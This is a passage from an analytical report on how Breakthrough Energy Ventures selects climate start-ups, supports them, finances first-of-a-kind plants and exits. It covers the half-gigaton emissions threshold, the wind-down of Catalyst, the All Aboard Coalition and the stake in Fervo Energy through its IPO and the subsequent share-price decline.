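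BEV has also been inconsistent about whether the threshold applies to a company or to its technology. In the 2023 presentation, BEV said it looks for companies that can achieve the cut themselves. On its website, Breakthrough Energy asks for companies that can create technologies with that potential "at scale". The 90% process could cut 2.21 gigatons across the whole market, so it passes easily if rivals' sales of the same technology count. If only the company's own sales count, the result depends on whether the company can become one of the world's largest cement producers.

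### Winning without a green premium

A company's market share will depend heavily on its price, so BEV also requires that the product eventually sell without a green premium. Suppose ordinary cement costs $100 a ton and the new cement costs $130, a green premium of $30. If the new cement won a quarter of the world market, buyers would pay about $31 billion extra every year, or about $56 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A few governments and companies might pay this for a few projects, but most builders would not.

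Gates makes the same point about poorer buyers. He told McDonnell of the news site Semafor that middle-income countries produce 60% of emissions and "will not adopt high-premium stuff". Guidero writes in Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026* (2026) that BEV avoids solutions that depend on "permanent premiums or subsidies".

The word "permanent" matters because new products nearly always cost more at first. Costs often follow Wright's law, which holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the new cement became 10% cheaper with each doubling, it would match the cost of ordinary cement after two and a half doublings, when cumulative production had reached 5.6 times its starting level. At 5% per doubling, it would need about five doublings, or 35 times the starting level. A modest error in estimating this percentage can therefore mean the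 difference between a premium that disappears early and one that lasts through dozens of plants, and someone has to buy the more expensive cement until the premium is gone.

BEV looks for products whose green premium is high today but could disappear. According to Callaway Climate Insights, Gates said that Breakthrough concentrates on areas where the premium is still very high, unlike solar power, which is already cheaper than fossil fuels. Eric Toone of Breakthrough Energy wrote in a newsletter that by December 2025 roughly half of global emissions had "zero green premium pathways", meaning routes to clean products that cost no more than polluting ones (Guidero and Toone, 2025, in *Field Note*). A pathway may not yet be a product on sale. In April 2026 Breakthrough Energy sorted the technologies it supports into those already cheaper than the polluting option, those at or near the same price,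 and those whose premium is still falling.

The test partly addresses van den Heuvel and Popp's point about weak demand, because a venture firm can choose companies whose customers would not have to pay more. It helps less with thin margins, since a company that only matches the going price of cement will earn what other cement makers earn. Brimstone, another BEV company, hopes to avoid thin margins by making several valuable products from the same rock.

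### How other investors estimate potential

BEV does not appear to have published its calculation for any company. Other climate investors have been more open about their methods, especially Prime Coalition, a non-profit that backs very young companies. Prime estimates each company's emissions reduction potential, which is the cut its technology would bring if it succeeded at scale. It requires a cumulative cut of half a gigaton by 2050, whereas BEV requires that much every year.

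To see how far apart the two thresholds are, one needs an assumption about how quickly a product spreads. Prime uses an S-shaped curve, on which sales start slowly, speed up and then level off:

share in year *y* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here *M* is the final market share, *k* sets how fast the product spreads, and *x* is the year in which it reaches half of *M*. With *k* at 0.5 and *x* at ten years, a technology that eventually cuts half a gigaton a year would cut about 10 gigatons over thirty years, twenty times Prime's minimum. A technology whose annual cuts levelled off at 25 million tons could satisfy Prime, but BEV would turn it down.

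The curve also shows how long the cut might take. If the 90% cement process eventually took a quarter of the market, then with the same settings it would be cutting more than half a gigaton a year between 14 and 15 years after its first sale. Published estimates of *k* often fall between 0.155 and 0.933, and at the low end the process would not reach that level until after year 24. Since BEV often invests before a company has sold anything, even a successful company may reach the threshold only after the fund has ended.

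Prime hired outside consultants to check its estimates. Dickie, Berger and Roca Massana (2021), in *Prime Coalition Inaugural Climate Impact Audit*, found that the choice of target market had the largest effect on the result for many companies and was nearly always a major source of uncertainty. Prime's method sets *M* at 100% of the target market because the estimate is meant to show what the technology could do, and Prime reviews the company's chances separately. Only four of the twelve models used 100%, and none included a justification for its values of *k* or *x*. In one model, a spreadsheet error overstated the potential emissions cut in one sector by a factor of 20, though the company still passed because of its other markets.

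The estimates still have some use despite these problems. The auditors judged that Prime's companies generally had a solid case for reaching its threshold, and the later models were better than the early ones. But Prime made these errors even though it publishes its method and pays for an audit, so BEV's unpublished estimates deserve at least as much caution.

In 2020 Prime and the firm Rho Impact turned Prime's method into CRANE, a free online tool that multiplies the emissions saved per unit by the number of units. BEV had joined the group advising on its design, according to GlobeNewswire's *CRANE Software Project Launches to Address Gap in Climate Impact Assessment Solutions* (2019). The auditors entered data from three of Prime's models into CRANE. Its results were similar to Prime's for two companies and about ten times as high for the third. Rho Impact has since moved CRANE into its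 newer platform, Koi, and kept the same basic equation (Koi's *CRANE Tier* (2026)).

Prime also convenes Project Frame, a group of climate investors that agrees on common methods. Project Frame's *II. Pre-Investment Methodology Roadmap* separates three estimates that investors might otherwise confuse. All of them multiply the saving per unit by a volume, but the volumes differ enormously, as an invented cement company shows:

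| Estimate | Volume | Invented example | Yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | the market the product could obtain | a quarter of world cement | 550 million tons |
| Planned | the company's sales forecast | ten plants making a million tons each | 5.4 million tons |
| Realised | past sales | 10,000 tons from a pilot plant | 5,400 tons |

BEV's threshold applies only to a company's potential emissions cut. That is reasonable for a company without a factory, since its planned cut might be tiny and its realised cut zero. But a company with a potential cut of 550 million tons could have a business plan that would deliver only 1% of it, and investors who hear only the larger number may not realise how much of the cut would have to come after the plan ends.

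### What the threshold leaves out

The rule does not account for a company's chance of success. One investor the auditors interviewed multiplies the cut in each of four outcomes by that outcome's probability, then adds the results. Suppose the 90% cement company has a 5% chance of cutting 0.55 gigatons a year, a 10% chance of cutting 0.3, a 25% chance of cutting 0.05 and a 60% chance of failing completely. Its expected cut is 0.07 gigatons a year. A simpler product with an 80% chance of cutting 0.1 gigatons a year has a slightly higher expected cut, 0.08 gigatons, but BEV's rule excludes it.

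BEV can fairly defend leaving out the odds of success, because probabilities for unproven technologies are mostly guesswork and a precise-looking average can hide that. The threshold is also only one filter, since BEV judges a company's science, team and market separately. But a filter that ignores the odds will favour ambitious plans over modest ones, and BEV's argument against small cuts "even if their technology is a surefire bet" overlooks how rarely ambitious plans succeed. Another of the interviewed investors offers a useful alternative by working out the market share a company would need to reach the threshold and then asking whether anyone believes it. For the 90% cement process, the managers would have to defend a market share of 22.6% instead of picking one themselves.

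Rival companies can also count the same tons. Brimstone and CarbonCure both want to clean up cement, a market with about 2.5 gigatons of emissions a year. At most five companies could each cut half a gigaton a year there, because a ton that one company eliminates is no longer there for the others to cut. Across the whole portfolio, Breakthrough Energy (2024) reported investments in more than 110 companies, each with the potential to cut at least half a gigaton a year. Together they would cut at least 55 gigatons a year, more than the world emits. The figures are consistent if most of the companies fail, as one would expect in venture capital, but they should not be added together.

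The hardest question is what would have happened without the company. If a competitor would have developed equally clean cement three years later, the company's contribution is three years of lower emissions. For a technology that cuts half a gigaton a year, that is 1.5 gigatons. Counting every ton for thirty years could give a figure several times larger. Project Frame's *Pre-Investment Considerations* calls this "additionality" and describes it as the most debated concept in its guidance. Project Frame's members could not agree on a final definition or a consistent way to measure it.

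Breakthrough Energy's *Emerging Climate Technology Framework* (2023) addresses part of this problem, but it was built for Catalyst rather than BEV. It estimates how a technology would spread under existing trends, then how much sooner it would spread with an early investment, and counts only the difference as the investment's effect. The framework assumes that every technology eventually succeeds, because Breakthrough Energy considered the risk of failure impossible to estimate. That assumption is optimistic even for Catalyst's projects, which have at least reached the large-prototype stage, and it would be much harder to defend for BEV's youngest companies.

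The emissions of the polluting product will change too. Fortune (2025) reported that Gates, in his October 2025 memo, cited forecasts of 30 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year in 2040, down from the 50 billion forecast a decade earlier. If the electricity that a new product saves becomes 40% cleaner, the product's cut shrinks from 0.5 gigatons to 0.3. A company that passed BEV's test in 2017 might therefore fail it today. Dickie and colleagues found that Prime's models handled such changes poorly.

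Some useful companies do not cut emissions directly. KoBold, a BEV investment, searches for mineral deposits. Cheaper minerals could lead to more electric cars, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the saving reaches car buyers and how they respond. Suppose a material becomes 20% cheaper, 30% of that change reaches the price of the car, and the car becomes 6% cheaper. If each 1% off the price raises sales by 1.5%, sales rise by 9%. If buyers respond a third as strongly, sales rise by 3%. An investor can justify very different estimates for such a company, so the threshold constrains BEV less here than in cement.

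### Why BEV might still want a simple rule

The strict cut-off may well exclude good ideas. Ten products that each cut 50 million tons a year would together do as much as one company that just meets the threshold, and they would not all depend on the same technology. Prime's Sarah Kearney told ImpactAlpha that calculations regularly show some companies to have a surprisingly large effect and others a smaller one than expected. A firm that rejected small-looking ideas without calculating their effect would miss some whose effect is large.

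But BEV's managers can follow only a limited number of companies closely, and ten small ones need more attention than one large one. Other investors are also most likely to fund the modest, nearly certain products. If an ordinary investor would have funded the product with an 80% chance of success, BEV's money adds little, however large the product's expected emissions cut. BEV's website lists filling "critical gaps in climate technology" among its other criteria, which should steer it towards companies that need its help. Prime tests this more directly by asking a committee of other investors whether a company would probably raise the money without Prime.

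Another of BEV's criteria, that a company can attract other investors, is in tension with this one. A company needs later investors to grow, but one that attracts them easily may not have needed BEV. The two criteria are compatible only if BEV's early money or expertise makes the company attractive to other investors.

The threshold also has a financial purpose. A company on a path to cutting half a gigaton of emissions is usually aiming at a market large enough to produce the rare, very large winners that a venture fund needs. For example, selling a quarter of the world's cement at $100 a ton would bring in about $100 billion a year. In the March 2023 presentation, BEV's Jim Cabot wrote "Returns = Impact" on one slide and turned it into a question on the next. The question is justified, because a company can have enormous sales of cement or electricity and make little profit.

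A shared unit also makes it possible to debate the rule. Analysts can dispute each part of an estimate of the tons of emissions a cement company could cut, but AI safety has no equally obvious unit for the risk a product removes.

### Whether the rule still governs in 2026

BEV still included the threshold in its public description in September 2024, but the firm's leaders have given it much less prominence in their writing since. Guidero leaves it out of his 2026 letter and makes the green premium the central test. Carmichael Roberts of BEV wrote in January that two principles had driven the work from the start, technical expertise and a commitment to building companies (Guidero and Roberts (2026), in *Field Note*). Neither principle concerns emissions, although BEV had presented the half-gigaton rule as one of its founding ideas.

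In his October 2025 memo, Gates, too, put improving lives above cutting emissions, Trellis reported. At BEV's investor meeting in Houston the following spring, discussions ranged from batteries and minerals to fully reusable rockets, which have no obvious way to cut half a gigaton of emissions.

None of this proves that BEV has dropped the rule, since investor letters and newsletters are short and leave much out. Dropping it may matter little in cement, steel or electricity, where a clean product that wins a large share of the market on price will cut emissions enormously with or without a threshold. It would matter more in the neighbouring fields that Guidero says BEV may enter, where a company could sell a cheap product at a profit and have almost no effect on the climate. If BEV showed its investors the estimated emissions cut and assumed market share behind each new investment, they could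 check whether such companies still have to meet the threshold.

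## Technical help and the money needed after venture capital

Once BEV has chosen a company, its staff have to help turn a laboratory result into something customers will buy. BEV hires people who can judge the science themselves, such as Phil Larochelle, who has a Harvard doctorate in physics and an MBA. He previously worked at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for early energy research, and at Google X, according to Caltech's *Phil Larochelle*. Rodi Guidero, the managing partner, is a lawyer. According to Breakthrough Energy, he also looks after some of Gates's personal investments from Gates's private office, so he works on two portfolios with different owners.

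BEV has published little about how it checks companies before investing. The best source is its own account of Antora Energy, a Californian company that makes thermal batteries.

### Antora Energy, from a trailer to South Dakota

Antora's battery uses cheap electricity to heat blocks of solid carbon to up to 2,400°C. The blocks stay hot for days and can supply a factory with heat around the clock. Antora has also developed thermophotovoltaic cells, which, rather like solar panels, turn light from the glowing blocks back into electricity.

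The company had 15 employees when it first met BEV, and had just moved out of a trailer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It had recently broken the world efficiency record for thermophotovoltaic cells, and it had a prototype that demonstrated the basic principles of its battery. Four public bodies, including ARPA-E and the National Science Foundation, had given it seed money, so other experts had presumably examined the science too. Breakthrough Energy says that BEV was also impressed by the team, the size of the market for industrial heat and how quickly the product could scale. BEV had to judge the last two for itself, because a prototype could not settle them.

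BEV co-led Antora's Series A round, which brought the company's total funding to $50 million. Christina Karapataki of BEV joined the board. Her colleague Sila Kiliccote, who had run a start-up, became a board observer, who can normally attend meetings but not vote. They advised on the product and the commercial plan, and introduced Antora to customers, financial partners and suppliers of renewable power. Breakthrough Energy's policy and communications staff also helped, though Antora can probably expect less of that help since the policy teams closed in 2025.

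In autumn 2023, about two years after its A round, Antora started up its first commercial-scale battery near Fresno, California. By May 2026 it had deployed a far larger system at a biofuel plant in Big Stone City, South Dakota. The project has 200 batteries and a new kind of electricity tariff, according to Canary Media's *The hidden innovation behind Antora’s massive new heat battery*. It stores 5 gigawatt-hours, or about 25 megawatt-hours per battery. Bonner (2026) reports in *Antora Energy closes US$550 million Series C* that Antora took less than 12 months from starting construction to delivering energy, and that the plant's operator, POET Bioprocessing, signed a long-term contract to buy the heat.

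The $550 million round closed in July 2026. Two other firms led it, BEV took part, and John Doerr was among the new investors. In October Antora announced a 5.8 gigawatt-hour project at a biorefinery in Pratt, Kansas. Bonner (2026), in *Antora Energy announces 5.8GWh ‘multi-day’ thermal energy storage project in Kansas, US*, names the Danish firm Copenhagen Infrastructure Partners as the lead investor, alongside an Australian investment firm and a Canadian pension plan. These investors are putting equity into the project, not just buying shares in Antora, so the company can build a large plant without having to fund all of it by selling more of its own shares.

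Breakthrough Energy chose Antora as its showcase in 2023, well before the South Dakota plant existed, so the choice did not rely on hindsight. Antora's progress is good evidence that BEV's staff judged the technology well. It is weaker evidence that their help mattered, because another investor co-led the Series A round and Antora might have found customers without BEV.

### Why BEV cannot pay for the factories

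A first-of-a-kind project typically needs a financing round of $100 million or more, according to ImpactAlpha's *All Aboard Coalition mobilizes co-investments in climate tech as federal funding falls*. By 2023 BEV had invested nearly $2 billion in more than 100 companies, an average of less than $20 million each. At $100 million per factory, a $1 billion fund could build ten, with nothing left for fees or research, and ten investments are few for a fund that expects most of them to fail. Building a factory for each of 100 companies would cost $10 billion, far more than all of BEV's funds hold, including the 2023 Select fund.

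A longer fund term does not reduce this cost and may add to it, because a company that waits five years for a factory has to pay its engineers in the meantime.

Venture capital is also an expensive way to finance a plant. Suppose a cement plant costs $200 million and makes a million tons a year. Investors who want a 20% return need $40 million in annual profit, or $40 a ton. Infrastructure investors, who buy assets such as power stations for their steady income, might accept 8%, or $16 a ton. If ordinary cement sells for $100 a ton, that $24 difference could determine whether the new cement has a green premium.

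Breakthrough Energy argues in *Crossing Death Valley* (2024) that there is plenty of this cheaper money, but that the investors who control it have rigid criteria, including millions of hours of operation. A new technology cannot have run for that long before anyone has built a plant. Jennifer Holmgren of the carbon recycling company LanzaTech said that banks "literally laugh at you" when you ask for a loan at this stage.

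Lenders and infrastructure investors also worry about construction and sales. Only about 10% of large capital projects finish on time and on budget, according to Breakthrough Energy (2023), so investors want contracts that specify who pays for delays. They also want customers to commit for years. Airlines usually buy fuel a few months ahead, but a new fuel plant needs contracts of at least ten years to attract investors. Wind and solar power relied on 20-year contracts with utilities to grow. BEV's introductions to customers can therefore help a company raise money as well as sell its product, provided the customers sign long enough contracts.

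### What the ten-to-one ratio shows

BEV's companies have raised ten dollars from others for every dollar BEV has invested, Guidero told the consulting firm BCG (2026). The total depends on how much BEV has invested, and its published figures are unclear. If the amount is still close to the $2 billion of 2023, the companies have raised about $20 billion from others. Breakthrough Energy (2024) says BEV had invested more than $3.5 billion, which would imply more than $35 billion from others. But the $3.5 billion figure matches the committed capital Breakthrough Energy reported at the time, and BEV had probably not yet spent all of that.

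For every dollar from BEV, its companies have had to raise ten elsewhere. This ratio is a sign of other investors' interest, but it also shows how much outside money the companies need.

An average like this can hide very uneven results. If BEV put $10 million into each of ten companies, and nine never raised another dollar while the tenth raised $1 billion, the ratio would still be ten to one. BEV has not published the median or the share of its companies that raised no further money.

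BEV should not be credited with the whole sum. It looks for companies that can attract other investors, so the companies it chose would have raised more than most even if it had done nothing after investing. Late rounds are also many times larger than early ones, so almost any early investor in a surviving company has a high ratio. And several investors can claim the same dollars. Five existing backers, including BEV, took part in Antora's $550 million round, and each could count most of that money as capital its own early investment had attracted.

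Some of the money came from governments with their own reasons for giving it. Quartz's *Bill Gates-led $1 billion energy fund is expanding its portfolio of startups* reported that two BEV companies, Form Energy and Quidnet Energy, had won federal research grants of $4 million and $3.3 million. Quidnet said the publicity from BEV's investment made it easier to recruit good people. That is a real benefit, but it concerns hiring, and the evidence comes from one company.

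A fairer test would compare BEV's companies with similar ones that it seriously considered but turned down. If the companies it backed had raised ten dollars per dollar and the rejected ones six, BEV might reasonably claim credit for some of the four-dollar difference. BEV could make this comparison from its own files, but does not appear to have published one.

### Catalyst: gifts and investments for first plants

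Breakthrough Energy launched Catalyst in 2021 to help pay for plants that venture funds could not finance. Catalyst had its own managers and its own money, so its stakes and grants are not part of BEV's portfolio.

Gates expected Catalyst to supply "maybe 10%" of a project's cost, with lenders, governments and other investors covering the rest. Jonah Goldman of Breakthrough Energy told Tech Brew, for *Bill Gates' climate fund mobilizes $1.5 billion* (2022), that all of Catalyst's money was "concessional", meaning it would accept a below-market return. If Catalyst asks for little or nothing back, the other investors can receive more of the plant's income, and may then accept a project that had looked too risky. Once the first plant has run for a while, the next should need less help.

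Gates compared this with the history of solar panels, which became cheap after Germany, Japan and other early buyers paid high prices for them. Catalyst began with four technologies: green hydrogen, sustainable aviation fuel, long-duration energy storage and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It later added manufacturing, including cement and steel. It had the same half-gigaton threshold as BEV and turned away ordinary wind and solar projects because they could find money elsewhere.

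The first seven corporate and philanthropic partners joined Breakthrough Energy Catalyst in September 2021. Microsoft gave a $100 million grant, according to Bank of America's *Breakthrough Energy Catalyst and Major Corporations Announce Partnership* (2021). Mining Weekly's *Gates raises $1bn as corporate CEOs join race to scale clean tech* reported that BlackRock's charitable foundation promised another $100 million over five years, and that the steelmaker ArcelorMittal promised the same amount as an equity investment. American Airlines also contributed $100 million. Some partners offered to buy the projects' products, either in addition to giving cash or instead of it. Breakthrough Energy told BCG that the philanthropic money went into a foundation, while other money was meant to earn a return.

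Catalyst brought in public money through partnerships. The largest active one, with the European Commission and the European Investment Bank, aimed to mobilise up to €840 million (Breakthrough Energy has also given the figure as €820 million). Catalyst made similar agreements with the British government and the US Energy Department.

Catalyst probably had somewhat more than $1 billion of its own to spend, although some sources report $1.5 billion. Breakthrough Energy writes on Catalyst's page that it raised "over $1 billion of direct capital", and Bloomberg and Axios also give more than $1 billion. Tech Brew reported in February 2022 that Catalyst had raised $1.5 billion, and Latitude Media, a climate news outlet, still used that figure in 2026. The larger figure was probably either a target or a broader count. It matches the $1.5 billion that Catalyst agreed in August 2021 to mobilise over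 three years alongside Energy Department funds, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Bill Gates & Energy Secretary Granholm Announce $1.5 Billion*, and "mobilise" could include product purchases and partners' money.

The $15 billion goal came from the larger figure, $1.5 billion, and the assumption that it would cover 10% of the projects' total cost. If $1 billion covers the same share, the total is only $10 billion.

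Catalyst's published commitments include these:

| Recipient | Commitment | Project |
|---|---|---|
| LanzaJet | $50 million grant | jet fuel from alcohol, Georgia |
| Xcel Energy | $20 million grant | two multi-day storage projects |
| Infinium | $75 million equity | fuel from waste carbon dioxide, Texas |
| Rondo Energy | €75 million partnership | three industrial heat batteries, Europe |
| Deep Sky | $40 million grant | carbon removal site, Alberta |
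| Fervo Energy | $100 million preferred equity | Cape Station geothermal plant, Utah |

Infinium's plant, Project Roadrunner, is the clearest example of the plan working. American Airlines, one of Catalyst's funders, signed a long-term contract for the fuel, according to Axios' *Breakthrough Energy's project financing group kicks off investments* (2023). The following September, the asset manager Brookfield committed up to $1.1 billion to Infinium's fuel projects. Breakthrough Energy says Catalyst's early support helped attract institutional money, though Brookfield may have had other reasons to invest. The Fervo money was also well timed, but it went into the Utah plant rather than into shares in Fervo, which has since gone public.

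### The end of new Catalyst investments

On 12 February 2026 Axios (2026) reported that Breakthrough Energy did not plan to raise a second Catalyst fund. Breakthrough Energy confirmed that Catalyst had stopped making new investments and had laid off staff, including its leader, Mario Fernandez. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that Catalyst had supported ten start-ups and spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars". The spokesperson would not say what would happen to the remaining money. If Catalyst had spent $800 million and its 10% assumption had held for every project, it would have mobilised $8 billion, a little over half its goal.

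Two people familiar with Catalyst told Axios's *Future of Energy* newsletter (2026) that its mixture of philanthropy and investment was hard to run and expand. They also said it had changed direction several times and could be slow. The mixture may be hard to run because donors want to know why a project needs a gift, while investors want to know when it will make money. A project that can convince investors has a weaker case for a gift.

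Catalyst had meanwhile lost its federal partners. Latitude Media reported that the Energy Department under President Trump cancelled hundreds of awards, worth billions of dollars in total, for hydrogen, carbon removal and other projects. Several companies funded by Catalyst lost awards, including Heirloom, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. ImpactAlpha reported that the government had also paused or revoked many loans from the department's Loan Programs Office, which had helped start-ups build their first plants. These cuts hurt Catalyst because it was designed to pay a tenth of the cost and find the rest elsewhere. But the complaints about its structure suggest that it would have had trouble even with a more supportive government.

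Lara Pierpoint, who runs the Trellis Climate program at Prime Coalition, called the halt "a huge blow" and told Latitude Media, "There isn’t a replacement for what Catalyst was doing." She works with donors who fund climate projects and said many of them now felt they could not fill the gap alone. Her program has an interest in attracting such donors, but few other funds did have close to $1 billion for first plants, and fewer still would accept a low return.

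Breakthrough Energy replied that Catalyst had built its initial portfolio and now needed a smaller team to manage it. It promised to publish lessons from the work, but said it was "too early to say" what would come next and did not name a replacement. A few months later, Breakthrough Energy's *Deployment in Action* still described the step from a first plant to repeated construction as "the central bottleneck". The organisation said it would help make projects attractive to investors, but announced no new money for them.

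### The All Aboard Coalition

In September 2025, five months before the Catalyst news, BEV and 13 other investment firms launched the All Aboard Coalition to tackle the same gap. Chris Anderson, the former head of TED, and Stan Miranda, who co-founded the investment adviser Partners Capital, organised it. The firms manage more than $60 billion between them but do not pool this money. A separate All Aboard Fund, with its own investors and managers, invests alongside them.

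The fund waits until at least three coalition members have each decided to invest a meaningful sum in the same round. Under the original plan, it would then automatically match their investment on the same terms as the lead investor, up to a limit for any one company. The managers would not need a large team to study each company, because three firms would already have done so with their own money at stake. Jason Scott of Spring Lane Capital, a member firm, said part of the idea was for the coalition's approval to persuade large institutional investors and banks to take a company seriously.

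*The All Aboard Fund*, a Stanford business school case (Bayne and Doshi, 2025), describes prospective investors' doubts about the fund. Investors feared that members would bring it only deals they could not finance elsewhere, and asked who would be accountable if an automatic investment failed. Some already had money in the members' own funds and could often join deals without paying a second set of fees.

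Anderson expected to close the fund at $300 million by the end of October 2025. By January 2026 it had $100 million, mostly from family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families. Miranda hoped to add pension funds, but the final total, announced in August, was $133 million, according to ESG Today's *VC Coalition All Aboard Raises $133 Million to Back Climate Tech Startups*. By then the coalition had grown to 20 members. Macdoch, another family office, was a significant investor.

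The fund has made three investments. In January 2026 it put $10 million into a $115 million round for Zanskar, which uses AI to find underground heat for power stations, ImpactAlpha reported in *All Aboard Coalition co-invests with climate VCs in Zanskar's geothermal exploration*. In May it added $22 million to a round for Terra CO2, a maker of low-carbon cement that Breakthrough Energy also backs, bringing the round to $147 million. The money will help pay for Terra's first commercial plant, in Texas. The fund's third investment was an undisclosed amount in Antora.

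These sums are useful but small. The fund supplied about 9% of Zanskar's round and 15% of Terra's, although members were expected to provide perhaps half of a typical round and the fund was expected to match them. The fund is also a poor substitute for Catalyst because it has about an eighth as much money and buys shares on the same terms as other investors, so it cannot give grants or accept a lower return to make a difficult project possible.

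Zanskar later secured up to $100 million in project finance. In *All Aboard Coalition backs ready-to-scale green cement maker Terra*, ImpactAlpha took this as a sign that the model was working. But Spring Lane Capital, one of the two firms that led the financing, is a coalition member and had led Zanskar's earlier round, so it did not need a signal from the fund.

The fund may add money where it is least needed. Its rule excludes any company that has not already convinced three investors, and Antora's July round had more offers of money than it could accept. This concern seems more serious than the opposite one, that the fund is left with companies other investors did not want, because its investments so far do not look like that.

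## Exits: how stakes have become cash or tradable shares

BEV can repay its investors mainly through exits. The best-documented exit so far came in May 2026, when the geothermal company Fervo Energy listed on Nasdaq. Fervo drills horizontal wells into hot rock, fractures the rock as shale gas drillers do, and circulates water through it to collect heat for generating electricity.

### Fervo's listing

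On 4 May, Fervo planned to sell 55.6 million shares at $21 to $24 each, according to Renaissance Capital's *Geothermal energy developer Fervo Energy sets terms for $1.2 billion IPO* (2026). Strong demand, helped by the AI industry's need for electricity, let it sell 70 million at $27 eight days later. The shares closed at $36.54 on 13 May, their first day of trading, which valued the company at more than $10 billion (JPT, *Geothermal Firm Fervo Energy Debuts on US Stock Market*).

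BEV received none of the money from Fervo's offering, because the company issued new shares to fund its power plants and existing shareholders sold none of theirs. The banks that ran the sale also used an option to buy another 10.5 million shares, which brought Fervo's proceeds to about $2 billion after costs, according to Fervo Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

Fervo's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,000, and it lost $88 million. Its first commercial plant, Cape Station in Utah, was still under construction, so the buyers were paying for the company's expected performance. Tim Latimer, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that Fervo expected to cut its costs to $5,500 per kilowatt later in the year, which he said would make it the cheapest form of power with or without tax credits.

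Few acquirers had been willing to buy earlier clean-energy companies at such an early stage. Fervo's investors got an exit without an acquirer, but only because stock market investors were willing to take the risk in May 2026.

### What BEV owned and what it paid

After Fervo Energy's offering, BEV held 14,074,589 Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, or 5.1% of that class. According to the prospectus, the original fund, BEV I, had 11,512,307 of these shares and BEV Select Fund I had 2,562,282. The combined stake was worth $380 million at the offer price and $514 million at the first day's close.

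This stake does not include Catalyst's $100 million investment in the Utah plant. It also excludes the Fervo shares that John Arnold, one of BEV's first investors, holds through his firm Centaurus Capital, which owned 4.6% of the Class A shares after the offering.

To compare these values with what BEV paid, one has to allow for a reverse split. As part of the listing, Fervo replaced every 10,000 existing shares with 7,194 new ones. This did not change the value of anyone's holding, but each new share represented a larger piece of the company. A price from before the split has to be divided by 0.7194 to be comparable with the $27 offer price. Select bought its shares on two occasions:

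| | December 2024 | December 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares bought | 1,420,131 | 2,141,563 | 3,561,694 |
| Price per old share | $5.28 | $8.17 | $7.02 |
| Price per new share | $7.34 | $11.36 | $9.76 |
| Cost | $7.5 million | $17.5 million | $25 million |
| Value at the $27 offer price | $27.6 million | $41.6 million | $69.2 million |
| Multiple | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Without the adjustment, the multiple on the first purchase would appear to be 5.1. The two purchases convert to exactly the number of shares Select held at the listing, so they account for its whole stake.

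The original fund's cost is harder to establish. Fervo's list of share sales to its major investors since the start of 2024 includes purchases by Select but none by the original fund, which therefore probably bought in the earlier A, B and C rounds. The main prices in those rounds were $0.77, $1.15 and $2.53 per pre-split share. The fund's 11.5 million shares were 16.0 million before the split, so they would have cost about $12 million at the lowest price and $41 million at the highest.

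The fund probably paid well over $12 million for its Fervo stake, because to pay that little it would have had to buy nearly all the shares Fervo sold in its A round. If it bought a third of its shares at each of the three prices, it paid about $24 million. The stake was worth $311 million at the offer price, which is between 8 and 25 times what the fund paid, or about 13 times if it bought in equal thirds.

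That $311 million equals almost a third of the original fund's roughly $1 billion, though Fervo probably received no more than 4% of the fund, which illustrates the power law in venture returns. Comparing the two funds also shows how much an early investor can gain by taking more risk. Select paid several times as much per share as the original fund, but by then Fervo had more evidence that its wells worked.

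### How the value changed before and after the listing

The table values all the Fervo shares each fund held at the time, first at the price in each funding round and then at the market price. All prices are per new share.

| Date | Price | Original fund's stake | Select's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, funding round | $3.52 | $41 million | none |
| December 2024, funding round | $7.34 | $85 million | $7.5 million |
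| December 2025, funding round | $11.36 | $131 million | $29 million |
| 12 May 2026, offer price | $27.00 | $311 million | $69 million |
| 13 May, first close | $36.54 | $421 million | $94 million |
| 2 September, close | $17.98 | $207 million | $46 million |
| Early October | $14.33 | $165 million | $37 million |
| 21 October | about $10 | $115 million | $26 million |

The values for the funding rounds are probably too high. Investors in those rounds bought preferred shares, whose owners are paid first if the company is sold. The newest preferred shares usually have the strongest rights, so older ones are worth less. When setting the terms of employees' stock options in 2025, Fervo's board valued an ordinary share at no more than $4.25, about half the $8.17 that investors paid for a preferred share that December. A fund that values all its shares at the latest round's price can therefore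 report a gain that it couldn't get by selling them.

The market prices come from real trades, but mostly of small numbers of shares. On 22 June the price was $36.74, and about 1.8 million shares had traded by 12:20 pm, according to FinancialContent's *Fervo Energy Company* (2026). BEV held more than seven times that many. If it had tried to sell them all within a few days, the price would probably have dropped, and BEV would have received less than the stake's nominal value of $517 million.

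### The bar on sales

BEV could not sell its Fervo shares in June. Like nearly all of the company's earlier shareholders, it had to wait 180 days from the prospectus date of 12 May. The banks that manage a listing usually insist on such a lock-up because the price could collapse if early investors all sold at once. Fervo's lock-up also barred hedging, so BEV could not lock in its profit by betting against the shares. J.P. Morgan and Bank of America could release shareholders early.

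Most of the paper gain had gone by the time the lock-up ended on Sunday 8 November. YCharts' *Fervo Energy Co. (FRVO)* shows that the shares had fallen to $17.98 by 2 September, and they were down to $14.33 by early October. Heatmap News' *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026) attributes the decline up to that point to rising interest rates, which had driven investors away from clean-energy shares in general, and to Fervo's warning in August that problems with its transmission partners might force it to cut its output for part of 2027.

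Then Morpheus Research, a short seller, published a report calling Cape Station "destined for failure". It alleged that temperatures were falling at Fervo's pilot project in Nevada, and that the Utah plant was losing water and would have trouble getting its power to customers. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Morpheus had a reason to exaggerate the problems. Heatmap News, which spent a week asking geothermal experts about the claims, concluded that the report raised real questions but that the truth was more complicated. It also noted that almost everyone who knows the field wants Fervo to succeed, so the experts may be biased in its favor. By 21 October the shares had fallen another 30%, to about $10.

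At that price the stake was worth $141 million, down from $514 million on the first day. Select's shares were worth roughly the $25 million it had paid for them. Those it bought in December 2025 had lost about $2 million, but a gain on its earlier, cheaper purchase made up the difference. The original fund's shares were still worth about three to nine times their cost, because it had paid so little. Investors who bought in the offering had lost 63%. Some of them have since gone to court. *What's Next for Fervo Energy Company Shareholders After 71% Stock Drop?* (2026), a notice from the law firm Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter LLP, describes a class action covering people who bought Fervo's shares.

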